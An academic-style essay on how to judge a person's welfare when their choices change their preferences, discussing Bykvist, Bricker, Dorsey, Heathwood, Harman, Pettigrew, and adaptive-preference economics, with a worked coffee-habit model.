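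Economists might prefer to reject World-Bound Well-Being and rely on comparisons alone. Bykvist's counterexample to this has the same form as the one he gives for periods. A person would rate both lives at −20 in w1 and both at 20 in w2. If only comparisons count, the lives are equally good for her, though she would detest one and love the other. Dominance can also produce a cycle among three lives, as Pairwise Dominance does among periods. Requiring all of a person's possible selves to agree would prevent the cycle but not the original contradiction, which involves only two lives and two selves who agree.

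Another option is to add up the columns, so that a life's value depends on how all the possible selves regard it. This is the idea behind Bricker's Analysis 0. In the example just given, both columns total zero, so the detested life and the loved one again come out equal. Bykvist also shows that the ranking of two lives can depend on a third:

| Attitudes in | towards w1 | towards w2 |
|---|---|---|
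| w1 | 0 | 20 |
| w2 | 0 | 20 |
| w3 | 50 | 5 |

Someone who could lead only w1 or w2 would prefer w2 whichever she led. She would love w2 while living it and be neutral towards w1 while living that. If w3 is also possible, the columns total 50 for w1 and 45 for w2, so w1 becomes better than w2. Bykvist sees no reason why the attitudes she would have in a third life should affect a choice between the other two. If we included every logically possible self, the totals would be uninformative, since for each self who favours a life we can imagine another who disfavours it equally strongly.

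The remaining possibility is to use the rows, so that a person's welfare depends on how they regard both the life they lead and the lives they missed. In *Prudence for Changing Selves*, Bykvist (2006) asks how to act prudently when our choices will shape our preferences, and McKerlie (2007) responds in *Comments on Krister Bykvist 'Prudence for Changing Selves'*. Bykvist credits McKerlie with an example in favour of counting regret. A man is satisfied with his career but deeply regrets never managing to write a book that expressed his best ideas. This regret plausibly makes him worse off.

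In its simplest form, the proposal takes a person's rating of their own life and subtracts their regret, which is how much higher they rate the best alternative. If someone rates their life at 10 and the best alternative at 20, their regret is 10 and their welfare is 0. Someone who rates their life at 5 and every alternative lower has no regret, so their welfare is 5 and they are better off than the first person.

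Bykvist tests this by adding a third life to the choice between w1 and w2. Both selves rate w1 at 0 and w2 at 20. The person would rate the third life at 0 in w1 and at 100 in w2. Her welfare is then −20 in w1 (0 less 20) and −60 in w2 (20 less 80). So w2 comes out worse, and bad for her, though she favours it strongly and both selves prefer it to w1. The blissful third life may not even be one she could have had.

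Bykvist considers two variations, which he also attributes to McKerlie. The first is that it is bad for people to have frustrated preferences between lives. But a person who leads the best life they can imagine still prefers their second choice to their third and their third to their fourth. On one definition of frustration, all these preferences are frustrated, because none of those lives happens. The second is that it is bad not to get each life one favours. The person with the best life is then again badly off in many respects, because they also favour the second-best life and do not have it. Bykvist replies that "the absence of a good does not make a bad".

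### The diagonal view for lives

Bykvist's own solution is to judge each life only by the attitude the person would have towards it while living it. The better life is the one the person would favour more, or disfavour less, while living it. A favoured life is better than a neutral one, and a neutral life is better than a disfavoured one. By his numbers, Sweden is better in the career example, by 8 to 0. In the marriage example, staying single is better for the woman, by 6 to −2, even though she will then wish she had married.

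This view is close to Bricker's Analysis 2, as Bykvist acknowledges, though Bricker did not distinguish favouring a life from preferring it to others. The view gives the same answer whichever life the person goes on to lead, so they can use it before deciding which to lead. It resolves the contradiction by keeping World-Bound Well-Being and giving up Dominance.

The drawback of the diagonal view is that it implies a life can be better for a person even if they would prefer the alternative whichever life they led. Suppose that in the contradictory grid w1 is marriage and w2 is single life. If the woman marries, she will be indifferent to her life but still prefer it to being single. If she stays single, she will love her life but think she would have loved being married even more. On the diagonal view, she is better off single, so a friend who wanted what was best for her would have to hope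 she stayed single, even though she would prefer marriage in either life.

This is easier to accept if we ask why the single woman values marriage so highly. If she knows that she would be indifferent to being married and still rates it at 8, she cannot be looking forward to enjoying it. She may think marriage is sacred, in which case her preference might reflect her view of a worthy life rather than of what would be good for her. But Bykvist cannot simply dismiss ideals, because he relies on them to show that informed selves can disagree. If a person's ideals for her own life help determine her welfare when she lives by them, it is not obvious why they should count for nothing when they favour a life she does not lead.

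Moreno's objection to the diagonal view for periods does not carry over easily to lives. She argues that a young person may object to the quiet old age they are going to have, and that it would be arbitrary to ignore this when judging how well off they are. Because that old age will happen, it can satisfy or frustrate what they want now. But if a woman who stays single wants a married life, that life never happens, so her wish can only be frustrated by its absence. This brings back the question of whether missing a preferred life makes her life worse.

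### Does regret count separately?

McKerlie agrees with the broad form of Bykvist's solution. If my choice will create one of two possible selves whose preferences conflict, the prudent choice is to create the one with the higher welfare. But one can accept this without accepting that a self's welfare depends only on how much they favour their own life. If regret lowers a person's welfare, we should still create the better-off self, but we need to count the regret when working out which self that is.

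In the 2006 version of the marriage case that McKerlie discusses, both possible selves prefer marriage, but the married self would hate his life and the single self would love his. Bykvist finds it obvious that the agent should stay single. McKerlie suggests that this judgment may reflect a belief that preferences between lives carry no weight against attitudes towards the life one leads.

The case cannot show this, because the gap between hating one's life and loving it is large enough to outweigh a preference even if that preference counts for something. We can test the stronger claim by making the gap small. Suppose a woman would rate married life at 5 and single life at −20 if she were married, but would rate single life at 6 and married life at 30 if she were single. She would strongly prefer marriage either way. On the diagonal view, single life is better, because 6 is more than 5.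 If preferences between lives have even a little weight, marriage is better.

Bykvist can reply that the numbers already include the regret. Since they measure attitudes towards whole lives, the single woman's 6 is her view of being single while wishing very much that she were married. Without this wish, she might have rated being single at 15. In McKerlie's example, we similarly need to know how the man feels about having his career while regretting the book he never wrote, not just how he feels about the career. Subtracting something for regret would then count it twice.

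This is convincing when regret is a feeling, since an unpleasant feeling is part of the life being assessed. It is less convincing when someone calmly judges that another life would have been better. Bykvist asks how missing a preferred life can make things worse if it causes no unwanted feelings. But desire theorists usually allow that things a person never feels can affect their welfare, and Bykvist himself later defended counting a writer's wish for posthumous fame towards the value of the writer's life. If fulfilling that wish can matter even though the writer never experiences it, a calm preference for another life might matter too. His better reply is that someone who doesn't get the life they prefer misses a good, which does not make their actual life bad. Even so, many would hesitate to call the single woman better off because of one point.

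### How much one possible self favours a life

That one-point difference also depends on comparing the strength of attitudes that could never exist together. Bykvist doesn't need this comparison when one life is favoured and the other is disfavoured or neutral, as in his examples and the contradictory grid. He does need it when both possible selves favour their lives, such as a philosopher who is happy in Wyoming and a taxi driver who is fairly happy in New York.

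Bykvist replies that we compare the strength of people's attitudes all the time, as when we say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath, and that this makes sense even if we disagree about how to explain it. He also suggests that favouring something could be defined as preferring it to something one feels neutral about. We could then compare how much two possible selves favour their lives by comparing how strongly each prefers their life to something neutral. An economist who compares the strength of possible selves' preferences has to make the same comparison, so Bykvist concludes that the diagonal view is no worse off in this respect.

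The definition gives both selves a common zero, because each has things they feel neutral about, but it doesn't give them a common unit. Suppose the philosopher's life is 6 steps above neutral on his scale and the taxi driver's is 4 steps above neutral on his. If each of the taxi driver's steps equals two of the philosopher's, the taxi driver's life is better. Bykvist's reply shows that economists who already compare the strength of different selves' preferences cannot object to the diagonal view on this ground. Someone who accepts only rankings can still object, since for them the view can rank a happy life above a miserable one but cannot rank two happy lives.

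A unit that both selves care about equally, such as avoiding a headache, works best when the choice leaves most of the person's character unchanged, as a change of job often does, and is less secure when the choice changes them profoundly. Bricker may be right that people can change as much within one life as they would differ between two, but we have less evidence when we compare lives. Someone who moves to Wyoming can remember disliking the country and say how much happier they are now. Nobody can remember a life they did not lead, so the philosopher has to estimate the taxi driver's satisfaction from what he knows about himself and about other people who drive taxis.

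## Whether later satisfaction shows that a change was good

If we judge each possible life by the preferences the person would have while living it, people can improve their lives either by changing the world to fit what they want or by changing what they want to fit the world. Bricker accepts this. He states prudence as two commands, the second of which is "Make your preferences conform to the world!" His would-be philosopher follows it when he moves to Wyoming and comes to love rodeos. But changing one's wants is sometimes much easier than changing the world, and it is hard to believe that someone who does so always fares as well as someone who gets what they originally wanted.

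### The complacency pill

Bricker's own test case is a "complacency pill" that would leave a person satisfied with anything. A man who refuses it will always find such contentment abhorrent. If he takes it, his earlier years of disgust also count against it in Bricker's lifetime average. But a strong enough pill can outweigh those years. Suppose he takes it at thirty and lives to eighty, rating the drugged life at −10 before he takes it and at 20 afterwards. That life averages (50 × 20 − 30 × 10) / 80 = 8.75, which is higher than the average for an ordinary life that he would rate at 6 throughout.

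Bricker replies that he would doubt whether the complacent person was him, and so whether his own preferences were being satisfied. He thinks a sharp enough break in someone's preferences is "tantamount to death". Taking the pill is then like suicide, and is prudent only if every other future is so bleak that the man would rather not exist. Bricker suspects that identity comes in degrees, so a full theory would also have to cover cases between death and survival.

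This reply is reasonable for a man who suddenly becomes content with everything, since he would have little of his old character left. But a slower pill could make him just as complacent over twenty years, changing a few preferences at a time. People survive large changes between the ages of twenty and forty, so it would be hard to say that this man had died. The reply also doesn't cover a pill that reconciled someone to a dull job and left the rest of their mind alone.

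### An addiction with a lifelong supply

Parfit imagines offering to make your life go better by injecting you with an addictive drug. Every morning for the rest of your life, you will wake with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and he will give you enough of the drug to satisfy it at once. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful. Zinke's *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* compares this offer with more radical ways of producing satisfied preferences.

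Parfit uses the case to separate two kinds of desire theory. Summative theories add up all of a person's satisfied desires and subtract the frustrated ones. Over forty years, an addict would satisfy about 14,600 intense desires and might have only one frustrated, the wish not to be an addict. So a summative theory that weights each desire by its strength implies that the drug makes the addict's life better, though hardly anyone would accept the offer.

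Counting duration as well as strength doesn't solve the problem. A craving that lasts two minutes each morning would total only about 490 hours in forty years, and your wish not to be an addict might outweigh it. But if Parfit made you wait half an hour for each injection, each craving would last longer before you satisfied it, and the theory would imply that the delay had made your life better.

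Global theories count only a person's preferences about their life as a whole, or about some part of it considered as a whole. The addict wants the injection each morning but prefers a life without the addiction. A global theory therefore implies that Parfit's offer is a bad one. This seems right, and it shows that the offer looks good largely when we count each craving separately.

But global preferences can change too. If the drug also made you glad to be an addict, it would count as good for you on a global theory that used your new preferences. The complacency pill changes what a person thinks of their whole life, so we can't decide whether to take it just by moving to a global theory.

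### Faith's choice

Dorsey's example involves a change that nobody would mistake for death. Faith is an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut and has the skill and training for it. She can take the last set of tests, or she can take a pill that will permanently make her prefer being a highly regarded pilot on Earth. Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence*, discusses the version of the case in Dorsey's book *A Theory of Prudence* (2021). Dorsey accepts that Faith would be equally well off either way, but he thinks that she ought, for her own sake, to become an astronaut. His argument runs roughly as follows:

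1. Reasons of prudence come from particular goods, the things that would make a person better off. They do not come from the person's total welfare, because a total is just a number, and there is nothing valuable in itself about a number.
2. If a desire theory is true, which things are goods for Faith depends on what she desires, so her goods can change over time. Past and future goods count equally with present ones.
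3. Something cannot count in favour of an act if it would be a good only because she performed that act.
4. Being an astronaut is already a good for Faith. Being a pilot on Earth would become one only if she took the pill, so it gives her no reason to take it.

In *Preferences and Prudential Reasons* (2018), Dorsey rules out two simpler explanations of why taking the pill seems a mistake. One is that changing one's preferences is difficult and might fail, but in his example the pill is certain to work. The other is that only idealised preferences matter, but we can suppose that the pill changes those as well.

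Richard Arneson raises the same difficulty in his essay on desire formation (2006), which Dorsey cites. Arneson, who favours an objective list theory, sees it as a problem for the desire theory itself. On a view like his, a new desire should be judged by whether its object is worth having. If flying on Earth is as worthwhile as going into space, the pill need not be a mistake. If flying on Earth is less worthwhile, the pill leaves Faith worse off even though she is satisfied.

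Heathwood defends neutrality between the two ways of satisfying a desire. He points out that someone can agree with Dorsey about Faith without separating prudence from welfare. They could instead adopt a view described by the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, on which a person's future good is what they would want now if they could accurately foresee and imagine all the consequences of their options. Faith now wants to be an astronaut, so on this view she would be better off as one.

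Bricker's average can have the same effect. Suppose Faith is thirty, will live to eighty, and would always rate an astronaut's life at 8. If she rates a pilot's life at 2 until she takes the pill at thirty and at 8 from then on, the pilot's life averages 5.75. For the two lives to have the same average, the pill would have to make her rate the pilot's life at about 12. So Dorsey and Heathwood can agree that she is equally well off in either life only because neither thinks her earlier wish reduces her welfare in the life with the pill. Heathwood thinks a satisfied desire benefits a person only if they still have it, while Dorsey thinks her earlier wish affects what she has reason to do.

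### Heathwood's other cases

Heathwood rejects Dorsey's verdict on Faith. He offers a variant with no pill, in which Faith would come to prefer remaining a pilot if she thought a little longer. She would learn nothing new, but being a pilot would appeal to her more. Dorsey's rule implies that she should choose now, before she changes her mind, which seems wrong. Heathwood suspects that people side with Dorsey partly because they dislike mind-altering pills. They may also be misled because Faith has wanted to be an astronaut for a long time and because being one seems a greater achievement.

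To remove all three, he describes a man called Riesen who must paint his new house white or gray. Riesen has never had a view on this. He now prefers white but would come to prefer gray if he thought about it for longer, and he will be happy with whichever color he picks. Heathwood thinks it makes no difference whether Riesen picks white now or thinks for longer and picks gray. Dorsey's rule seems to imply that thinking for longer would be a mistake.

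This example may remove too much. Dorsey had already considered preferences that people don't mind losing, and he doubts that such whims represent a person's values well enough to affect their welfare. So he can set Riesen aside and keep his verdict on Faith. The variant in which she thinks for longer is harder to dismiss, though it is hard to imagine someone changing her mind about her life's ambition without suspecting that she has learned something about herself.

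Heathwood's last case is the most difficult for Dorsey. Steven has severe depression, and either of two drugs would cure him permanently. Drug C would also make him prefer cold weather, and Drug W would make him prefer warm weather. He will spend the rest of his life in Fargo, North Dakota, which is cold. He doesn't care now about the weather or about whether he will like it. He should obviously take Drug C. But he would like the cold only if he took that drug, so Dorsey's rule seems to exclude the only reason for choosing it over Drug W.

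A defender could say that once Steven is cured he will want to like the place where he lives, whichever drug he took, and that only Drug C would satisfy this wish. But Drug C would still seem better for someone who never formed the wish. Steven's case therefore shows that the preferences a choice would create can give a reason to make that choice. It doesn't show that they count for as much as the preferences a person already has, because Steven has no existing preferences about the weather.

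### Whether existing preferences come first

A natural compromise is to satisfy existing preferences where possible and change them only where it is not. Zinke considers such a rule within a moral theory that tells us to satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. She supports it with the example of a teenage daughter who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that lessons won't improve. Her parents cannot satisfy this preference, so they should encourage her to take up painting or sport. The rule favours the tests for Faith, since she can pass them. It also lets Steven choose Drug C.

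To show why the rule is needed, Zinke imagines a machine that deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and creates strong preferences for whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, the machine makes people want it to be even. If everyone used the machine, nobody would have a frustrated preference. People might object that they don't want anyone to interfere with their preferences, but the machine could change that preference first.

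Her difficulty is that a theory that values only satisfied preferences gives no reason for the rule that the preferences people already have should come first. The obvious reasons, such as autonomy or being the author of one's own preferences, introduce another value.

*The Desire Machine*, a paper about a similar device, examines whether it would help to require that people change their desires only in ways that make the whole set more coherent. This would favour small changes over surgery. But ordinary growing up would also violate the requirement, because an adult's desires are not just a more coherent version of those they had at five. At most, the requirement implies that people should not enter the machine, and they would still count as very well off once inside.

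The paper's solution is that satisfying a desire benefits a person more when the desire is fitting, meaning that its object is worth wanting. The machine makes its users want everything to stay as it is, including every injustice that occurs, so they stop acting. Few of these desires are fitting, so satisfying them adds little to the users' welfare. Which desires are fitting can vary between individuals, since it is fitting for a dog to want dog food but not for its owner. But it doesn't depend on what the individual actually wants, and the paper concedes that adopting this standard means giving up a purely subjective theory of welfare.

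### Sour grapes and small mercies

Few people will face a choice like Faith's, but circumstances can change what people want without any pill. An adapted preference is one that a person has lowered or reshaped to fit limited options. The classic example is Aesop's fox, who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster asked why satisfying people's wants should be the test of a good policy if those wants depend on what people can get. If we judge by the fox's new preference, he is no worse off when the grapes are kept out of his reach.

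Elster thought the fault in such preferences lay in how they arise. The fox stops wanting the grapes because he is frustrated that he can't have them, and he neither chooses this change nor notices it. Elster contrasted this with deliberately shaping one's own character, as a Stoic or a Buddhist might, which he did not think objectionable in the same way.

The economist Amartya Sen argued that people adapt to long deprivation by learning to take pleasure in small mercies and to want only what seems possible, so their contentment hides how badly off they are. One of his examples was a 1944 health survey near Calcutta, in which nearly half the widowers but hardly any of the widows described their health as poor or indifferent, though widows were generally more deprived. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in India for less pay than the men and accepted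 this as the way things were. Both concluded that we should judge how people are doing by what they are able to do and be, such as living in good health or getting an education, rather than by whether they are satisfied.

Everyone's preferences adapt to some extent to what is available. Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that a person can have good reason to act on an adapted preference if they endorse it on reflection. The fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour may be mistaken, but someone who gives up a hopeless ambition, thinks it over and is content with their life may not be.

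### Adjustment and resignation

Jayamma's case seems different from that of a keen runner who comes to love gardening after her knees give out at sixty. Most people would say that the runner has adjusted well and that Jayamma has resigned herself to an injustice. If facts about what the two women want and how they came to want it could alone explain this difference, a preference theory could account for it without a list of objective goods.

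Elster's test, whether the change was deliberate, does not distinguish the runner from Jayamma. The runner may never have decided to like gardening, and Jayamma may have consciously decided to stop minding her wages. Bruckner's test does not distinguish them either if Jayamma has considered her position carefully and approves of how she has come to see it. Users of the complacency pill would also pass this test. It also doesn't help to ask whether the old preference would return if the old options did. Jayamma might want equal pay as soon as someone offered it, but the runner might also start running again if a surgeon repaired her knees, and nobody would conclude that she had merely resigned herself to gardening.

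Zinke's rule does better. An employer could have satisfied Jayamma's original preference by paying her the same as the men, and did not, whereas nobody can restore the runner's knees. This difference explains why Jayamma's case is an injustice, and the explanation does not require that money or equality be good for her whether or not she wants it. But it does not show that her contentment is worth any less to her than the runner's is to the runner. Jayamma could no more raise her wages alone than the runner could cure her knees, so each may have been sensible to learn to be content.

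A preference theorist can argue that Jayamma is worse off than she feels by pointing to her other preferences. Someone who has stopped objecting to her wages may still hate being tired and want her children to have enough to eat, and higher pay would help with both. People seldom adapt so completely that no such preferences remain. When they do, a theory that uses only current preferences gives no grounds for saying that someone is worse off than she feels. A theory that also counts earlier preferences gives such grounds if she once wanted more, but not if she grew up expecting nothing else. For those last cases, Sen and Nussbaum need an account of the good that is independent of preferences, and it is hard to see how anyone could do without one.

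### Being glad afterwards

Someone deciding whether to change their life may reason that they should if they will be glad they did. Harman examines this reasoning in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009). It is often sensible. For example, she was deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film, realised that she would be glad the next day to have worked, and concluded that she should work.

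But the same reasoning can support bad decisions. A fourteen-year-old knows that if she conceives now, she will love her child and be glad she had him. She should still wait until she is older. In Harman's more controversial example, a deaf baby's parents can choose a cochlear implant, which would enable him to hear speech. If they refuse, deafness will shape his character, interests and friendships, and they will love the person he becomes and won't wish he were different. Harman thinks they should still choose the implant.

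The later gladness does not rest on an error in either case. Harman excludes cases such as a drug that makes people pleased with terrible choices. The mother can admit that waiting would have been better for her and still reasonably prefer that her son exist. According to Harman, this is because what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom we love. The girl does not yet love the child, so she lacks the reason that will later justify her preference.

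Harman therefore rejects a principle she calls Reflection for Desires, which says that if you expect to have a reasonable preference in future, and will be no worse placed to judge then than you are now, you should have that preference already. Her deafness example depends on a disputed view of disability, but her objection to the principle requires only that the parents are not obliged to prefer refusing the implant. She doesn't think deaf adults who are glad to be deaf are showing sour grapes. She thinks their preference is entirely reasonable, but that it doesn't show deafness is as good for them as hearing.

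A simpler objection to the girl's reasoning is that if she waits, she will love a different child and be glad she waited, so the same argument supports both choices. Harman agrees, but points out that people often conclude from this that either choice is fine. She thinks that would be a mistake here, because the girl's life will go much better if she waits.

Choosing the option one would later be gladder to have chosen is no better. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and can barely afford to support her family. A fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off, but Mary would love the child so much that she could not bear the thought of the child not existing. If she stopped at four, she would be only mildly glad that she had.

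Mary's gladness does not refute the diagonal view, which compares how she would regard each life while living it. Harman uses "glad" to mean preferring what happened to what would have happened otherwise. Mary could strongly prefer her life with five children to the alternative and still, because she is exhausted and short of money, favour it less than she would have favoured an easier life had she lived it.

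Harman holds that expecting to be glad of a choice is evidence that the choice is good, but that other facts can undermine this evidence, such as the fact that the gladness would come from love for a particular person. She notes that a desire theory makes a stronger claim, that having satisfied desires afterwards can be what makes the choice right. Her examples therefore do not directly refute the desire theory, but they do show that a person's later endorsement of a change is weak evidence of how well the change served them.

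The same caution applies to other people's reports. Someone wondering whether to have children may ask parents, who will say they are glad they did. In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (2015), Harman considers the objection that this makes parents unreliable witnesses, but she thinks a woman can still decide rationally by relying on testimony.

### Replies to Harman

Other philosophers accept that the gladness is reasonable but explain it differently, according to the abstracts in PhilArchive's *Citations of "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning*. Kieran Setiya (2014) argues that our attitude changes because of the moral impact of the child's existence, not because of attachment or love. Camil Golub (2019) appeals to personal attachments and to our identity as people with a particular history, which would also explain why people don't wish their own lives had gone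 very differently. On either account, the reason for being glad arises only after the choice, which is the part of Harman's argument that matters here.

Pettigrew argues against Reflection for Desires without appealing to love. Harman allows that a similar principle may hold for beliefs, because beliefs always aim at the truth, so a better-informed later belief is like an expert's. Pettigrew argues that the principle is too strong even for beliefs. Someone who has just taken magic mushrooms may know that in ten minutes they will be confident they are floating in outer space, but they should not believe it now. Restricting the principle to rational beliefs doesn't help. Suppose the evidence about a stock market crash permits any degree of confidence from 44% to 47%. A person who is 45% confident, and knows that they will drift to 46% without learning anything, need not move to 46% now.

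He applies this to a man called Franklin, whose pension scheme offers to give part of his pension to charity. Franklin now prefers health charities, but knows that by retirement he will prefer educational ones. Neither preference is irrational, and he will know no more about the charities' merits when he retires than he does now. So even if preferences were opinions about what is valuable, Franklin would have no obligation to adopt his later opinion now. A later preference has special authority only if the person will have learned something by then.

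Pettigrew's weighted average gives the later self some influence without letting it decide alone. In his version of Harman's problem, Deborah has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, but waiting three months avoids that risk. Whichever child she has, she will come to prefer that child to any other. Suppose she now rates having the child at risk at 2 and having the other at 8, and will later rate whichever she has at 9. The two choices tie on her later ratings alone. With equal weights, waiting scores 8.5 and conceiving now scores 5.5, and waiting scores higher whenever her present ratings have any weight at all.

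The tie-breaker fails if Deborah's bond with the child at risk would be stronger. If she would later rate having that child at 10 and the other still at 9, and her later self has nine-tenths of the weight, conceiving now scores 9.2 and waiting scores 8.9. Pettigrew could say that such lopsided weights are unreasonable, but on his account they would not be irrational.

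## How economists judge welfare when tastes depend on choices

Economists usually judge people's welfare by what they choose, not by whether they are glad of it afterwards. If someone takes tea when they could have had coffee, they reveal that they prefer tea, and enough consistent choices reveal a ranking of options. As Bernheim explains, when choices are consistent, calling one thing "revealed preferred" to another just means that the person chooses it when both are available. Standard welfare economics then treats the ranking as a measure of welfare, so a policy makes someone better off if it gives them something they rank higher.

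Judging people's welfare by their choices works only if their ranking of the options stays the same. Suppose a town replaces a car park with a swimming pool. The residents would have voted to keep the car park, but they come to love swimming and would now vote to keep the pool. The change made them worse off by their old ranking and better off by their new one, and their choices don't show which ranking to use. Von Weizsäcker (2005), in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, asks how we can evaluate an economic system "with a measuring rod that itself changes with the system". Economists call tastes endogenous when we use them to evaluate choices, prices or institutions that also shape them.

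In *Welfare economics of variable tastes* (1953), Harsanyi took up the problem of judging welfare when tastes change, but many economists were happy to leave it to others. Albert and Hahnel, in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, quote Milton Friedman's view that how wants form is a matter for psychologists. They reply that economists cannot properly compare economic systems without studying this.

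### A coffee habit

A simple model shows what goes wrong. A woman has £60 a week to spend on coffee and everything else. She gets used to coffee, so each week the first cups, up to half the number she drank the week before, only keep off a headache. She ranks the combinations she could buy by this score:

(cups − half of last week's cups) × pounds left for other things

When coffee costs £2 a cup, she settles at 20 cups a week and has £20 left. The first 10 cups prevent the headache, so her score is the other 10 cups times the £20 she has left, or 200. One cup more or less would give her 198.

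The café then cuts its price to £1. In the first week she buys 35 cups, which gives her the highest score she can get, (35 − 10) × 25 = 625. She is now used to 35 cups, so she buys about 39 the next week and eventually settles at 40. The price cut raises her weekly consumption by 15 cups in the short run and 20 in the long run.

The amounts she settles at look like the choices of someone with fixed tastes. At any price, she ends up with the affordable combination that has the highest value of cups² × pounds. An economist could estimate this formula from her long-run demand and take it to be her real preference, but she does not rank her options by it in any week.

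Now suppose someone offers her two weekly packages. Package A is 16 cups and £25 for other things, and package B is 24 cups and £10.

| Her score for | Package A | Package B |
|---|---|---|
| when used to A | 200 | 160 |
| when used to B | 100 | 120 |

She prefers whichever package she is used to, much as Bykvist's philosopher would come to prefer either Oxford or Sweden. Her choices give two rankings, and standard welfare economics has no way to choose between them.

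### Ranking by small improvements

Von Weizsäcker doesn't think we can compare A and B directly when a person's tastes adapt to each of them. He asks instead whether the person could get from one to the other by a series of steps, each of which is an improvement by the tastes they have when they take it.

The woman can get from B to A in this way, if she has time to get used to each package before the next change:

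1. She is used to 24 cups and £10, which scores 120. She would prefer 21 cups and £13.50, which scores 121.5.
2. Once she is used to 21 cups, that package scores 141.75. She would prefer 18 cups and £19, which scores 142.5.
3. Once she is used to 18 cups, that package scores 171. She would prefer package A, which scores 175.

No such series leads from A to B. Suppose she is used to *x* cups and £*y*, and is offered *x′* cups and £*y′*. She prefers the offer if (*x′* − *x*/2)*y′* > (*x*/2)*y*. When both sides are multiplied by *x*/2, the right-hand side becomes *x*²*y*/4. The left-hand side becomes (*x*/2)(*x′* − *x*/2)*y′*, which is at most *x′*²*y′*/4, because two numbers that add up to *x′* cannot have a product greater than (*x′*/2)². So every step she prefers raises cups² × pounds. This quantity is 6,400 for A and 5,760 for B, so A is better in von Weizsäcker's sense.

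He first proved a result of this kind in 1971, for two goods. He recalls that many theorists doubted it would hold for more, and that nobody followed it up. In 2005 he extended it to any number of goods. He showed that, under certain conditions, there is a single ranking that places one bundle of goods above another exactly when the person can reach it from the other by improvements. This ranking also generates the person's long-run demand.

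One condition is that people always prefer more of everything, whatever they are used to. Another is that the consumption they settle at depends on prices, not on the tastes they started with. Demand must also be unique at any given prices and tastes, and preferences must be continuous.

The most important condition is that a series of improvements never leads back to where it began. According to von Weizsäcker (2014), in *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, if past consumption influences preferences, this condition holds if and only if preferences are adaptive. He calls preferences adaptive, roughly, when people value what they have more than they would if they were used to something else, and so resist change. The term is less pejorative here than in Elster's discussion of sour grapes.

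Some people have the opposite tendency. A man who soon tires of wherever he lives might pay £500 to move from the town to the coast and another £500 to move back a year later. He prefers each move when he makes it, yet after two years he is in the same house with £1,000 less. His preference for each move is therefore no evidence that his life is getting better.

The theorem also leaves out several of the changes that make the problem hard. Von Weizsäcker's model excludes changes that come with age, so it cannot compare the adventurous youth and the quiet old age in Nagel's example. He also says that the theorem does not simply carry over to goods that come only in whole numbers. The woman got from B to A through packages with intermediate amounts of coffee, but there are no intermediate amounts between adopting a child and not adopting one. Without intermediate steps, a person who prefers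 whichever life they are used to may have no series of improvements leading from either life to the other.

The ranking does have an advantage in cases of deprivation. Someone who has got used to having very little still counts as badly off, because the theory assumes they would prefer more of everything. This covers a worker who would still take a raise despite being used to low pay, but not someone too resigned to want one, because the theorem assumes there are no such people.

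### Do improvements add up to a better life?

Pollak (1978), in *Endogenous tastes in demand and welfare analysis*, questions whether we can learn anything about welfare from long-run demand. The coffee drinker shows why one might doubt it. Suppose coffee costs £1 a cup and she has been drinking 30 cups a week. Fifteen of them keep off the headache, and she has £30 left, so her score is 15 × 30 = 450. She could score 506 that week by drinking 38 cups, so she buys more. But she gets used to it and ends up drinking 40 cups a week, where her score is only 20 × 20 = 400.

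Each change was an improvement by the tastes she had at the time, so 40 cups is better than 30 on von Weizsäcker's ranking, by 32,000 to 27,000. But if her scores measure how much she likes her life, she has ended up liking it less, and 30 cups would be better on the diagonal view.

We cannot tell from her choices who is right. Suppose we multiply all her scores in a given week by half the number of cups she drank the week before. This doesn't change what she buys, because it scales all of that week's options equally. But the life with 30 cups now scores 6,750 and the life with 40 cups scores 8,000, which reverses their order. Von Weizsäcker accepts this limitation, saying that utilities based on different tastes "are not comparable". He therefore assumes that a person who is used to their starting bundle prefers a path of improvements to staying there, even knowing that their tastes will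 adapt. He calls this the Improvement Axiom.

He finds the axiom highly plausible, and it is plausible for rising incomes. But if the woman knew that the extra coffee would soon do little more than prevent worse headaches, she might well prefer to stay at 30 cups. The axiom assumes she would not prefer this, so it doesn't answer the worry that habits can make people worse off through a series of choices that each look attractive.

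### The claim that tastes do not change

Another response is to deny that the woman's tastes change. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, propose that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and look for a change in prices or incomes when behaviour changes.

In Stigler and Becker's theory, people ultimately want things like music appreciation, not the goods they buy, and they produce these things using goods, time and skill. Someone who listens to a lot of good music builds up "consumption capital", the ability to get more out of each hour of listening. Appreciation then takes them less time, so they choose more of it. According to the theory, they have only become better at enjoying music, though to an observer they seem to have acquired a taste for it.

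Harmful addictions work the other way. A heroin user wants euphoria, and each dose reduces their capacity to produce it later. The same euphoria then takes more heroin, so they settle for less euphoria. But if they are reluctant to cut back on it, they use more and more heroin to produce the smaller amount.

The coffee habit fits this pattern. We can say that the woman has always wanted alertness, and that she produces it with the cups beyond those that keep off the headache. Her score is then alertness times pounds. Because this formula never changes, we can compare her scores from different weeks, and 30 cups a week is better for her than 40. If she looked ahead and cared equally about every week, she would see that each cup now cancels the effect of half a cup next week, and she would settle at 30. Stigler and Becker note that, if we apply the assumption of stable tastes consistently,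 people should not discount the future.

Becker and Kevin Murphy developed the idea further in their 1988 theory of rational addiction, in which people plan their consumption of addictive goods over time but can give the future less weight than the present. In the coffee example, a woman who gave each week half the weight of the one before would settle at 36 cups, while one who ignored the future would settle at 40.

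Stigler and Becker conclude that someone who uses heroin after accurately anticipating its bad effects is better off than they would be if someone prevented them from using it. This is because, in their theory, the person has already taken into account everything the habit will do to them. But the condition fails for anyone who underestimates how a habit will grow, or who gives in to a temptation they had planned to resist.

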